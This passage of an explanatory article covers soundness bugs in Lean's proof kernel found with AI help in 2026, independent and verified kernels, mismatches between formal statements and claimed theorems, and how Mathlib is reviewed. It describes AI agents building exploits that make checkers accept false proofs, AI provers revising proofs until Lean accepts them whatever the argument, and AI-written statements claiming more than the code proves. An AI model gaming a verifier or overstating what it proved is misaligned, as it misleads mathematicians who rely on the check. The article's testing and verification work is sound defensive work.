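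The false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's bug was in its handling of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. When a new type appears inside another type, as trees do inside a list, the kernel builds a helper type, and while doing so it could drop an argument without checking it. nanoda did check that argument, but the copy used was a week old and failed to check a name in one kind of expression. The argument that Lean dropped was an expression of that kind. Bailey's project had fixed the problem a week before anyone reported Lean's bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

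Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and found several more programming mistakes. nanoda caught all of them. The August release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), mark two of the summer's fixes as mattering to people who used Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. One fixed the Collatz bug. The other fixed a case in which the kernel failed to recognize that a type might be a logical statement.

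The search continued in August with OpenAI's internal models, and Selsam reported three more routes to `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered which terms it had found to be equal, and the way it combined these results could make its next answer depend on the order of earlier questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this, and nanoda rejected both.
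- When the kernel couldn't determine whether a type was a logical statement, it assumed that it wasn't, and so skipped a safeguard. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean, another kernel, did not have the bug.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need in order to run, could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory. Kernels that don't use this runtime were safe.

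All three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The same release also prevents Lean from building with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could cause unsound results in rare cases. GMP was also part of the trusted base, though few users would have thought of it.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different sort of flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a very short proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text string. For extreme inputs, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers, so a proof that used native evaluation could derive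 a contradiction. The axiom report for the theorem lists an extra axiom for the native calculation, which a reader who followed the manual would have noticed. The developers fixed a memory problem about three hours after the bug report and the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code within five days.

No single kernel would have stopped every problem found that summer. The nanoda kernel did best, but it had a bug of its own in July and shared another with Lean in August.

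### Why a port makes a poor second opinion

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented lean4lean as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It is written in Lean itself, and at the time it could check all of Mathlib while running 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But Carneiro translated much of it closely from the official C++ code, and the translated code for inductive types reproduced the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some bugs with the original.

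Suppose, for illustration, that Lean's kernel accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and so does a second kernel. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad proof in a million gets past both. But if the second kernel is a port of the first and accepts 80% of the bad proofs the first accepts, one in 1,250 gets past both, which is hardly better than using one kernel.

The figure of one in a million applies only to accidents. An attacker can look for a bug in each kernel and exploit both in the same proof, as the Collatz project did. This works only when both kernels have a usable bug at the same time. If each kernel has a bug the attacker knows about on one day in ten, and these bugs occur independently, the attacker can succeed on one day in a hundred. This is still a real improvement over a single kernel, but it depends on users installing fixes promptly.

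Having different authors doesn't guarantee that two checkers will have different errors either. Bailey wrote nanoda independently, but it still accepted one of the August exploits. Two programmers who implement the same rules can easily overlook the same awkward case.

### Testing and verifying the kernels

One response has been to test kernels against each other in public. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 borderline cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks the checkers by fewest invalid proofs accepted, then by fewest valid proofs rejected, then by speed. Several tests come from the summer's bugs. In late November the official kernel gave the right answer on all 247 tests with an expected outcome, but 9 of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

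Fewer than 36 independent checks are available. One checker, tenet, appears in C#, Haskell and Java versions, and the official kernel has two entries. Others, such as the ones in COBOL and TeX, can't check all of Mathlib. When the arena was new, Breitner said on Lean's Zulip that it tests only whether a checker judges an exported proof correctly, which is one part of the larger problem. It doesn't test the sandbox or the export step.

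The Lean FRO has also made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces `lake check`, a command added in Lean 4.35. It exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a separate program, all inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels called con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops with an error if it detects memory corruption. Users run `lake check` on their own projects. For a possibly malicious proof from someone else, Lean's manual still recommends Comparator, which also compares the statements.

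Con-leche is the first kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all of its types and terms as sets in a way that makes every theorem true. `False` is true in no model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

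The proof follows a model that Carneiro had already worked out, and it assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Relying on con-leche also means trusting some software. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in it could in principle have let through a faulty proof. An export of con-leche is one of the larger tests in the arena, and many checkers, including nanoda, accept it. If the export includes the consistency proof, as its size of 669 megabytes suggests, the proof no longer depends on one kernel. The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, and these could also contain bugs.

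Con-ron is meant to reduce this last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is fairly safe from compiler errors. Con-ron would not help against a mistake in the consistency proof, because its guarantee depends on the same proof.

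Con-leche is fast despite being verified. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel. A later measurement in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives con-leche 17.0 minutes of processor time, about half the official kernel's 33.7. The arena calculates these times from instruction counts and ignores any gain from running on several threads. Con-leche declines some inputs, including three of the arena's invalid proofs and six of its valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't make it unsound.

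Lean4lean may become more useful as a verified kernel than as a second checker. Carneiro's project includes a formal account of Lean's type theory and an unfinished proof that the kernel follows it. The finished parts didn't cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was, and de Moura says completing the proof would have exposed it. Because lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel, verifying it is a good way to find mistakes in the official one. In October, de Moura expected the work to take a few more months.

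### Rechecking very large developments

An independent kernel can recheck only what Lean exports. Mathlib's 2.5 million lines of source code become a 5.9-gigabyte file of 112 million lines, because the export includes everything the elaborator filled in. The official kernel needs 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check that file.

Many computers can manage that, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much longer than Mathlib, and a project on the General Courtade–Kumar theorem is longer still, at over 50 million lines. If resource use grew in proportion to the source code, the Courtade–Kumar project would produce an export of nearly 120 gigabytes, and the official kernel would need about 200 gigabytes of memory and 11 hours of processor time to check it. At the same rate, a library of more than a billion lines, which some users have proposed, would take over nine days and about 4 terabytes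 of memory. These are rough estimates, because proofs differ in how much work they require per line.

A faster kernel would reduce checking time. The quickest checker in the arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, and another, gruszka, needs only 2.7 gigabytes of memory. But a growing library changes every day, and the external checkers start from the beginning each time. De Moura says the current approach doesn't scale to developments of this size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact binary export format and on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel recheck only what has changed. Until these exist, the very large AI-written developments will be the hardest to recheck independently, and they are also the least likely to have had a human reader.

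### Paulson's objection

Some people doubt that Lean should store proof terms at all. The best-known critic is Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which appeared two days after Gopinathan's bug report, he calls stored proofs a dead weight.

Isabelle uses a design that the computer scientist Robin Milner devised half a century ago. The programming language has a protected type for theorems, and only the kernel's rules of inference, which a tactic may apply in any order, can create a value of that type. The system can therefore discard each step after carrying it out, which saves a great deal of memory.

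Defenders of proof terms reply that an independent checker can check a stored proof. Paulson answered that he knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error the main kernel had missed, and that nanoda had also failed in the Collatz case. He also argued that systems with proof terms put too much into their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle instead constructs such types from a few basic axioms, which takes a lot of work but happens outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

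His point about the track record soon went out of date. De Moura's postmortem, two days later, reported that nanoda had caught all the additional bugs Selsam found. In August, nanoda also rejected both exploits of the equality bug. But in these cases somebody was looking for flaws. It would be stronger evidence if a second kernel had exposed a false theorem that people already believed.

The postmortem contains an answer to Paulson's charge that proof terms are dead weight, though it doesn't mention him. Some users had suggested restricting metaprograms so that they couldn't send malformed definitions to the kernel. De Moura replied that an attacker could still write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. Proof terms make this possible because they can be sent to a different process from the one that ran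 the author's code. Without them, checking a theorem a second time would mean running that code again. This is a good answer for proofs from strangers or AI systems, but it is less convincing for mathematicians who only check their own work, since they rarely need the protection and the proof terms still take up memory.

Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size has held up better. Several of the summer's other fixes also concerned inductive types, and the Lean FRO is now renovating the kernel. Arthur Adjedj, who is doing much of that work, is also developing simpler kernels. But storing proofs doesn't require a large kernel, since Metamath also stores complete proofs and its checkers are tiny.

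## Whether the formal statement says what is claimed

Even a perfect kernel can't catch a mistake in the statement of a theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In slightly different notation, his version reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
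  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ becomes 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the definition, because a definition can describe a false statement. According to *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), the theorem that Anthropic's AI proved has three more hypotheses, which require a, b and c to be greater than 0.

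Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly discover Buzzard's mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the statement included the three missing hypotheses but also, by accident, `c ≤ a`. Then cⁿ is at most aⁿ, and bⁿ is positive, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. The proof takes a few lines and the kernel accepts it, but the theorem it proves has almost nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

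### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean repository, especially one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Tools such as the axiom report, Comparator and independent kernels can do most of the checking for the last three. Checking that the formal and informal statements match takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code.

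Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes what AI agents found in November when they asked these questions about the 26 Lean files of a website they had written. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on `Classical.choice`, an axiom the agents had promised on the site to avoid, because the new version used a different proof of a basic library fact. The agents repaired both problems, and six kernels accepted all 26 files. But when the agents compared the files with the site's prose, they found thirteen statements that claimed more than the Lean code proved, which no kernel could have detected. The case is small, and AI agents also did the comparison, so they may have missed some.

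### Statements too long to read

The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is two lines long, and any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the error. Other statements are much harder to check because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need.

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is, roughly, a claim about which features of smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Someone has proposed a Lean version of the statement for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems. In mid-November, the proposed version relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Mathlib doesn't yet have some of what the statement needs, such as the cycle class map, which records how a smaller shape sits inside the larger one.

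The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, for which Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem states that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, and its file imports over 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning. At 50 lines a page, that is over 110 pages to check, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

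Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out some errors. If a faulty definition left the Monster, the largest sporadic group, off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, every finite simple group would still be on it. The theorem could still be proved, but it would be weaker than the real classification.

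The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so not even this evidence is available. The people formalizing it can test their definitions by proving known special cases, but this takes a lot of extra work and is only a partial check.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

The problem arose on a much larger scale with the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into what it calls 372 families.

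It is hard to say how many of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard gives the share as around 45% and later refers to 290 theorems with code, but 290 is only 40% of 722. The percentage probably counts families, while the 290 counts papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156, had a complete Lean certificate. Two days earlier, *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, had given a count of 162. The article treats this as 22% of the 722 papers, but it is also 44% of the 372 families, which is close to the other two percentages. A family contains about two papers on average, so 290 papers would also fit. This is only an inference from the arithmetic. The counts may also reflect different dates, because OpenAI was planning to add more formalizations.

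Buzzard found that for roughly 38 of the 290, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If the 290 are papers, that leaves about 252, or 35% of the release, with Lean code that states the main result.

One of the 38 is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The conjecture is that multiplicity, a number that measures how badly behaved a ring is at a point, can't go down in a certain kind of larger ring. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Its statement is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, which can't detect this sort of gap because it compares the proof with the challenge file and not with the paper. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy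 hypothesis, a problem in topology, has the same gap.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formalizations of "many of the proofs" and more to come. In the repository's README, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the company warns that the papers are at different stages of verification and that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues." Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were still unfinished. The risk is that readers will see Lean code beside a paper and assume it covers the main theorem.

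Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard said people had still not tested many of the papers systematically, though he had no reason to think the tests would fail.

### Proofs that depart from the written argument

A Lean proof can prove exactly the intended theorem and still tell readers little about the written proof that comes with it. It helps to keep three questions apart:

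- *Does Lean have a valid proof of the formal theorem?* Kernels and Comparator can answer this.
- *Is it the intended theorem?* Someone has to read the statement and its definitions.
- *Does the formal proof follow the written argument?* Someone has to compare the two proofs step by step. Buzzard's list doesn't include this question, because the theorem can be true either way.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares written proofs with their Lean versions. It starts with a small experiment in which the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean their proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but their written proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x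 − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

This happens for the same reason that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs departed from its plans. These systems revise a proof until Lean accepts it, regardless of which argument the proof uses. If the written argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one to succeed.

The main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One step in the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction, and bounds the size of the solution and its derivatives in terms of F. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different bounds:

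```
paper   first m derivatives of φ  ≤  C × first m + 4 derivatives of F
Lean    first m derivatives of φ  ≤  K × first m + 5 derivatives of F
```

Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each extra derivative of F that the proof uses lowers the bound by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for their sum over all frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma that uses fourth powers instead of cubes, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

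This difference doesn't affect the theorem, because F has derivatives of every order. The paper's bound also looks correct, since the sum it relies on converges. But Lean has not checked that bound, so anyone who uses it elsewhere has to rely on the written proof.

A second, more substantial difference is in a later step, which helps to show that two solutions must be identical. In this step, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that relate pressure to velocity here. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, so it does not verify the paper's use of the harder case.

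Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim to have found an error in OpenAI's paper. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. Their examples support this, but "mistranslation" seems too strong a word for what the examples show. OpenAI describes the repository as formalizing the "results" in its papers. By that description, OpenAI doesn't promise that the Lean code follows every argument, although a reader could reasonably take "results" to include the lemmas.

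The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists and meaningless otherwise. No algorithm can decide in every such case whether n exists, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. An AI therefore can't always determine which passages it should refuse to translate.

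Repeating the attempt until Lean accepts the code doesn't help, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set, `sInf`, returns 0 when a set of natural numbers is empty. For example, the equation x + y = n has a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without one. The Lean version nevertheless sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the number is undefined in the textbook.

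The impossibility result has little bearing on ordinary papers. It rules out a translator that handles every conceivable text correctly, and a human translator can't do that either. A careful translator can state the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis, or decline the passage. Conventions like the one for `sInf` are a more practical worry, because a reader who doesn't know them can study a Lean statement closely and still misunderstand it.

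How much it matters that a formal proof differs from the informal one depends on what people want from it. Liehr and colleagues, writing for mathematicians who want to know whether their results are correct, say that in a one-off check the code's only purpose is to compile the theorem. By that standard OpenAI's Lean proof succeeded. Asher compared selected passages of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the published papers and found that it follows the classical strategy in outline but often differs in detail. Some lemmas, for example, cover only the particular curves that the proof needs. None of the differences Asher investigated established an error in either version. The comparison was partial and relied on AI agents, but it suggests that such differences are normal and often harmless.

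Differences between a written proof and its Lean version matter more to people who read proofs to learn from them. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. The methods in a written proof are often more useful to other mathematicians than the theorem. If the Lean proof uses different methods, it gives those mathematicians no assurance about the methods they will want to reuse.

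### Making statements easier to check

The simplest remedy is to put the statement in a short file of its own, so that a reader doesn't have to search for it in a large project. The Palomar registry, which opened in August 2026, requires this. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. The Lean FRO and ICARM, a research institute for computer-aided mathematics, incubated it. Each entry refers to a fixed version of a project with three main parts:

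- a challenge file, which states the results in a short and readable form
- a solution module, which contains the proof and can be any length
- a file called `formalization.yaml`, which describes the results in ordinary language and discloses, among other things, how much of the work was automated.

Palomar runs Comparator to confirm that the solution proves exactly what is in the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the ordinary description appears to match the formal statement. The site's front page, *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, says that Palomar publishes the exact statement, the libraries used and the review comments. Readers can limit the list to results that use only Mathlib, which leaves them fewer definitions to check.

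Tao stresses that these checks fall well short of peer review. The language model's judgment is the weaker of the two. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with the translations checked mainly by other AI systems. Meta claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one of the books. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Jack McCarthy examined that book and could not find a single target statement without a fatal error. Models have improved since then, but one that misunderstands a definition when writing a statement could also misunderstand it when reviewing one.

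An earlier project, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026), proposed a registry on Lean's Zulip in which human experts sign off that the formal statements match the literature. Expert review is a better check, but experts have limited time, and the registry had entries for two repositories when it was announced in February. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* tries to speed up the experts' work by showing the original text and the Lean statement side by side, with links to each definition. DeepMind warns that people still need to verify that the two match.

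Mathematicians can also practice spotting errors in formal statements. When Liehr and colleagues taught their research community to read Lean, they had a language model write two versions of a theorem, a correct one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and then tried to identify the correct one.

Formal Conjectures instead fixes the statement before anyone has a proof. Its contributors write open problems in Lean and leave the proofs blank, so a developer whose AI later solves one doesn't choose what counts as a solution. The collection also gives AI systems problems to work on. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent working in Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. A shared statement can still be wrong, and an unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

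None of these remedies helps much when a short statement depends on thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions. The lean-eval benchmark mostly avoids the problem by choosing theorems that need only Mathlib and perhaps a page of additional setup. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes more setup than that because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. The statement will become much easier to check once Mathlib has those definitions and its reviewers have examined them.

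## How Mathlib is governed, reviewed and maintained

A little over fifty people review Mathlib, and most of them have other jobs. Anyone may propose a change to the library (a pull request) or comment on one, but only a maintainer can accept it.

### Who decides

Rothgang (2025), in *Growing mathlib*, a set of slides from October of that year, counted 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, of whom 26 were maintainers. People gain these roles in different ways:

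- A contributor needs only an accepted pull request.
- A reviewer has already submitted good code and given useful reviews, and the maintainers appoint people on that basis. A reviewer who is not a maintainer can recommend a pull request but can't accept it.
- A maintainer joins at the invitation of the current maintainers, though anyone may nominate a candidate. Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers*, a page on the project's website, says that terms last two years and normally renew unless the person has become inactive or wants to stop.

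This arrangement dates from 2022. In July, Commelin (2022) told the community in *PSA* that the queue of pull requests had "sky-rocketed" and that neglected ones were causing a lot of unnecessary stress. Two months later, Commelin (2022) explained in *mathlib organization* what the maintainers thought had gone wrong. The 25 maintainers reviewed code, ran the test servers, moderated the chat, looked after the website and discussed funding. New maintainers took on all these responsibilities at once, so the group hesitated to add anyone. It also discussed everything in one private channel, including much that could have been public.

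The reorganization created the role of reviewer, handed other tasks to separate teams and moved more discussion into the open. Nine people had agreed to become reviewers by the end of September, and two more joined in October. An admin team now handles procedure, such as how to hold a vote or what to do when people can't agree. The maintainers elected the first admin team, and *New teams* (Macbeth, 2022) lists its eight members, including de Moura. According to Lean Community's *Admin team*, the members of all the teams now elect the admin team every year, with equal votes. A code of conduct team handles reports of bad behavior.

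Ordinary contributors have little formal power, because the maintainers choose their own successors and only team members vote for the admin team. Commelin compares maintainers to journal editors, and journals are governed in much the same way. Mathlib is open source, so people who disagree could copy it and carry on separately, but they would have to maintain the copy themselves.

Mathlib had 25 maintainers in September 2022, 28 in January 2025, 26 that October and 28 in June 2026, while the library more than doubled in length. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of the library's upkeep, reports that the number of maintainers keeps growing steadily, but these counts don't really support that. The growth has been among reviewers, who have taken over a good part of the work. Of 4,986 merged pull requests that Rothgang counted, a reviewer had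 approved 1,659 before a maintainer accepted them.

The Mathlib Initiative pays some people to review, but it has no authority over the library. When it announced its plans, the contributor Chris Hughes worried that outsiders wouldn't realize this, since the Initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. He raised the concern in a thread opened by Massot (2025), *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*.

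### The path of a pull request

A pull request waiting for a maintainer in May 2026 adds a theorem about graphs, or networks of points and connections. If every point in a large enough network connects to slightly more than half of the others, the network contains three groups of points, as large as you like, in which every point connects to every point in the other two groups. The theorem covers any number of groups and is a step toward the well-known Erdős–Stone theorem. Lean Community's *Maintainers page* lists the pull request with 323 new lines, two changed files and 19 comments.

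*Submission.* The author works on a separate copy of Mathlib and then opens a pull request. Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks for many small pull requests instead of one large one, because small ones are easier to review. A bot keeps a pull request off the review queue until everything it depends on is in the library. The graph theorem depended on seven earlier pull requests, and all seven were ticked off by May.

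Mathlib's servers automatically build the library with a proposed change included and run linters, programs that check code for style, structure and known pitfalls. They also look for `sorry`, new axioms and attempts to tamper with Lean's environment.

*Labels.* A script adds a label for the subject, in this case `t-combinatorics`. Other labels record the pull request's status, such as `WIP` for work in progress, or whether AI wrote a substantial part of it. The `easy` label is for changes that a reviewer can approve immediately. It generally doesn't apply to pull requests that change more than 25 lines or add a definition. Another script posts a summary of any renamed theorems and any changes to imports between files.

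A pull request joins the review queue once it passes the checks and has no label that holds it back. A program then suggests a reviewer at random from people who know the subject and have time.

A reviewer who wants changes leaves comments and adds the label `awaiting-author`, which takes the pull request off the queue. After making the changes, the author removes the label and the pull request rejoins the queue. This can happen several times.

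*Merge.* A satisfied reviewer writes `maintainer merge`, which notifies the maintainers. The graph theorem had reached this stage. A maintainer who agrees writes `bors merge`, or lets the author do so after final corrections. A bot called bors then adds the change to the newest version of the library, builds it again, and merges the change only if everything still works. This build is needed because two pull requests that work separately can fail together, for example if one deletes a lemma that the other uses.

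### What reviewers ask for

The automatic checks have usually settled whether the proofs are correct, so reviewers concentrate on whether the code belongs in the library. The theorem about even numbers from the first section would fail, although the kernel accepts it. Mathlib already has a definition called `Even` and a theorem that reads roughly as follows:

```
theorem Even.add [AddCommSemigroup α] {m n : α}
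    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)
```

Here `α` can be any type with an addition in which order and grouping don't matter, so the same theorem covers natural numbers, integers, polynomials and matrices. A reviewer would ask the author to delete `IsEven` and use `Even`. If both stayed, someone who had proved a fact about `IsEven` would have to prove that the two definitions agree before combining that fact with Mathlib's facts about `Even`.

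Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* calls for this generality throughout. A calculus textbook can define derivatives for the real numbers alone, but Mathlib's definition also works for the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use. Theorems should assume as little as possible, because everyone who uses a theorem has to prove its assumptions. They should also conclude as much as possible. If a proof that a suitable point exists can be strengthened to give a whole region of such points, the stronger version is preferred.

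Names and locations matter for more practical reasons. A theorem's name follows its statement, so a user who wants to multiply out a sum can guess that the name contains `mul_add`. If a theorem is in the wrong file, it may be unavailable to the people who need it, or they may have to import a lot of unrelated material to use it.

These demands would be excessive for a collection of separate projects. But Mathlib is a single library because, as Rothgang puts it, any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes mathematicians integrating their projects with one another rather than each building separately on a small common core.

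New definitions get the most scrutiny. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), a doctoral thesis by a Mathlib contributor, says definitions should be harder to add because a bad one can make the library worse. The thesis also gives an example of a gap that expert reviewers can miss, and that the experienced users who write most of Mathlib seldom notice. If a function sends m things to n things and never sends two to the same one, then m is at most n. Mathlib had a general theorem stating this in terms of the number of elements of a type. But a beginner is likely to use `Fin m`, the standard type with m elements, and Lean doesn't automatically treat m as the number of elements of `Fin m`. Adding a second, seemingly redundant theorem solves the problem.

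In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a rough measure of how often contributors revise code that already builds. They collected the accepted versions of 11,409 pull requests. For 3,687 of these (about a third), they also found an earlier version that built successfully before the author revised it. Some authors presumably made the changes without being asked, so this isn't a count of reviewers' requests.

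The same researchers tested whether AI could tell the finished versions from the unfinished ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but identified only 12% of the others as not ready, which is hardly better than approving everything. The test was somewhat unfair, because people abandon pull requests for reasons that the code doesn't reveal. Newer models may also do better. Even so, the result suggests that reviewers' judgment was still hard to automate in early 2026.

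### The queue and Little's law

In August 2024 Mathlib had about 1,000 open pull requests. In *Number of open PRs*, a thread Tan (2024) started, the maintainer Kim Morrison called this an "embarrassing disaster," with a smiley. Rothgang then sorted the pull requests. About 200, or one in five, were waiting for review. Another 230 were waiting for their authors, 230 were unfinished, 150 depended on other pull requests, and 65 only had to resolve a conflict with newer code. Many of the rest were probably experiments.

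The total has grown since then, to about 1,300 in March 2025 and about 1,500 later that year. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for October 2025 to September 2026 says that about 300 were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks, and calls the queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth. Some pull requests wait much longer. One, on a dashboard that Baanen and colleagues reproduce, had been in review for 66 days and had 146 comments and two approvals, but nobody was assigned to it.

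A result from the study of queues called Little's law connects these figures:

```
average number waiting = average arrivals per week × average wait in weeks
```

The average number of items in a queue is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so Mathlib's queue of 300 pull requests and wait of two weeks imply about 150 arrivals a week. A pull request rejoins the queue every time its author finishes the requested changes, so each arrival is a round of review. Rothgang's 4,986 merged pull requests go back to roughly the middle of 2024, which is 75 to 95 merges a week. That would mean one and a half to two rounds of review for each merged pull request, ignoring those that were never merged.

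This is only an estimate. Little's law uses the average wait, but the roadmap gives the median. If a few very long waits raise the average to three weeks, the estimate falls to 100 arrivals a week. The law also assumes that the queue's length is roughly constant.

The Initiative's goal was to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026. If there were 150 rounds a week, with 90% taking four days on average and the other 10% taking four weeks, the average wait would be 6.4 days and the queue would hold about 137 pull requests, less than half as many as before. The slow 10% would account for 60 of those, so it makes sense to look for the pull requests that are stuck.

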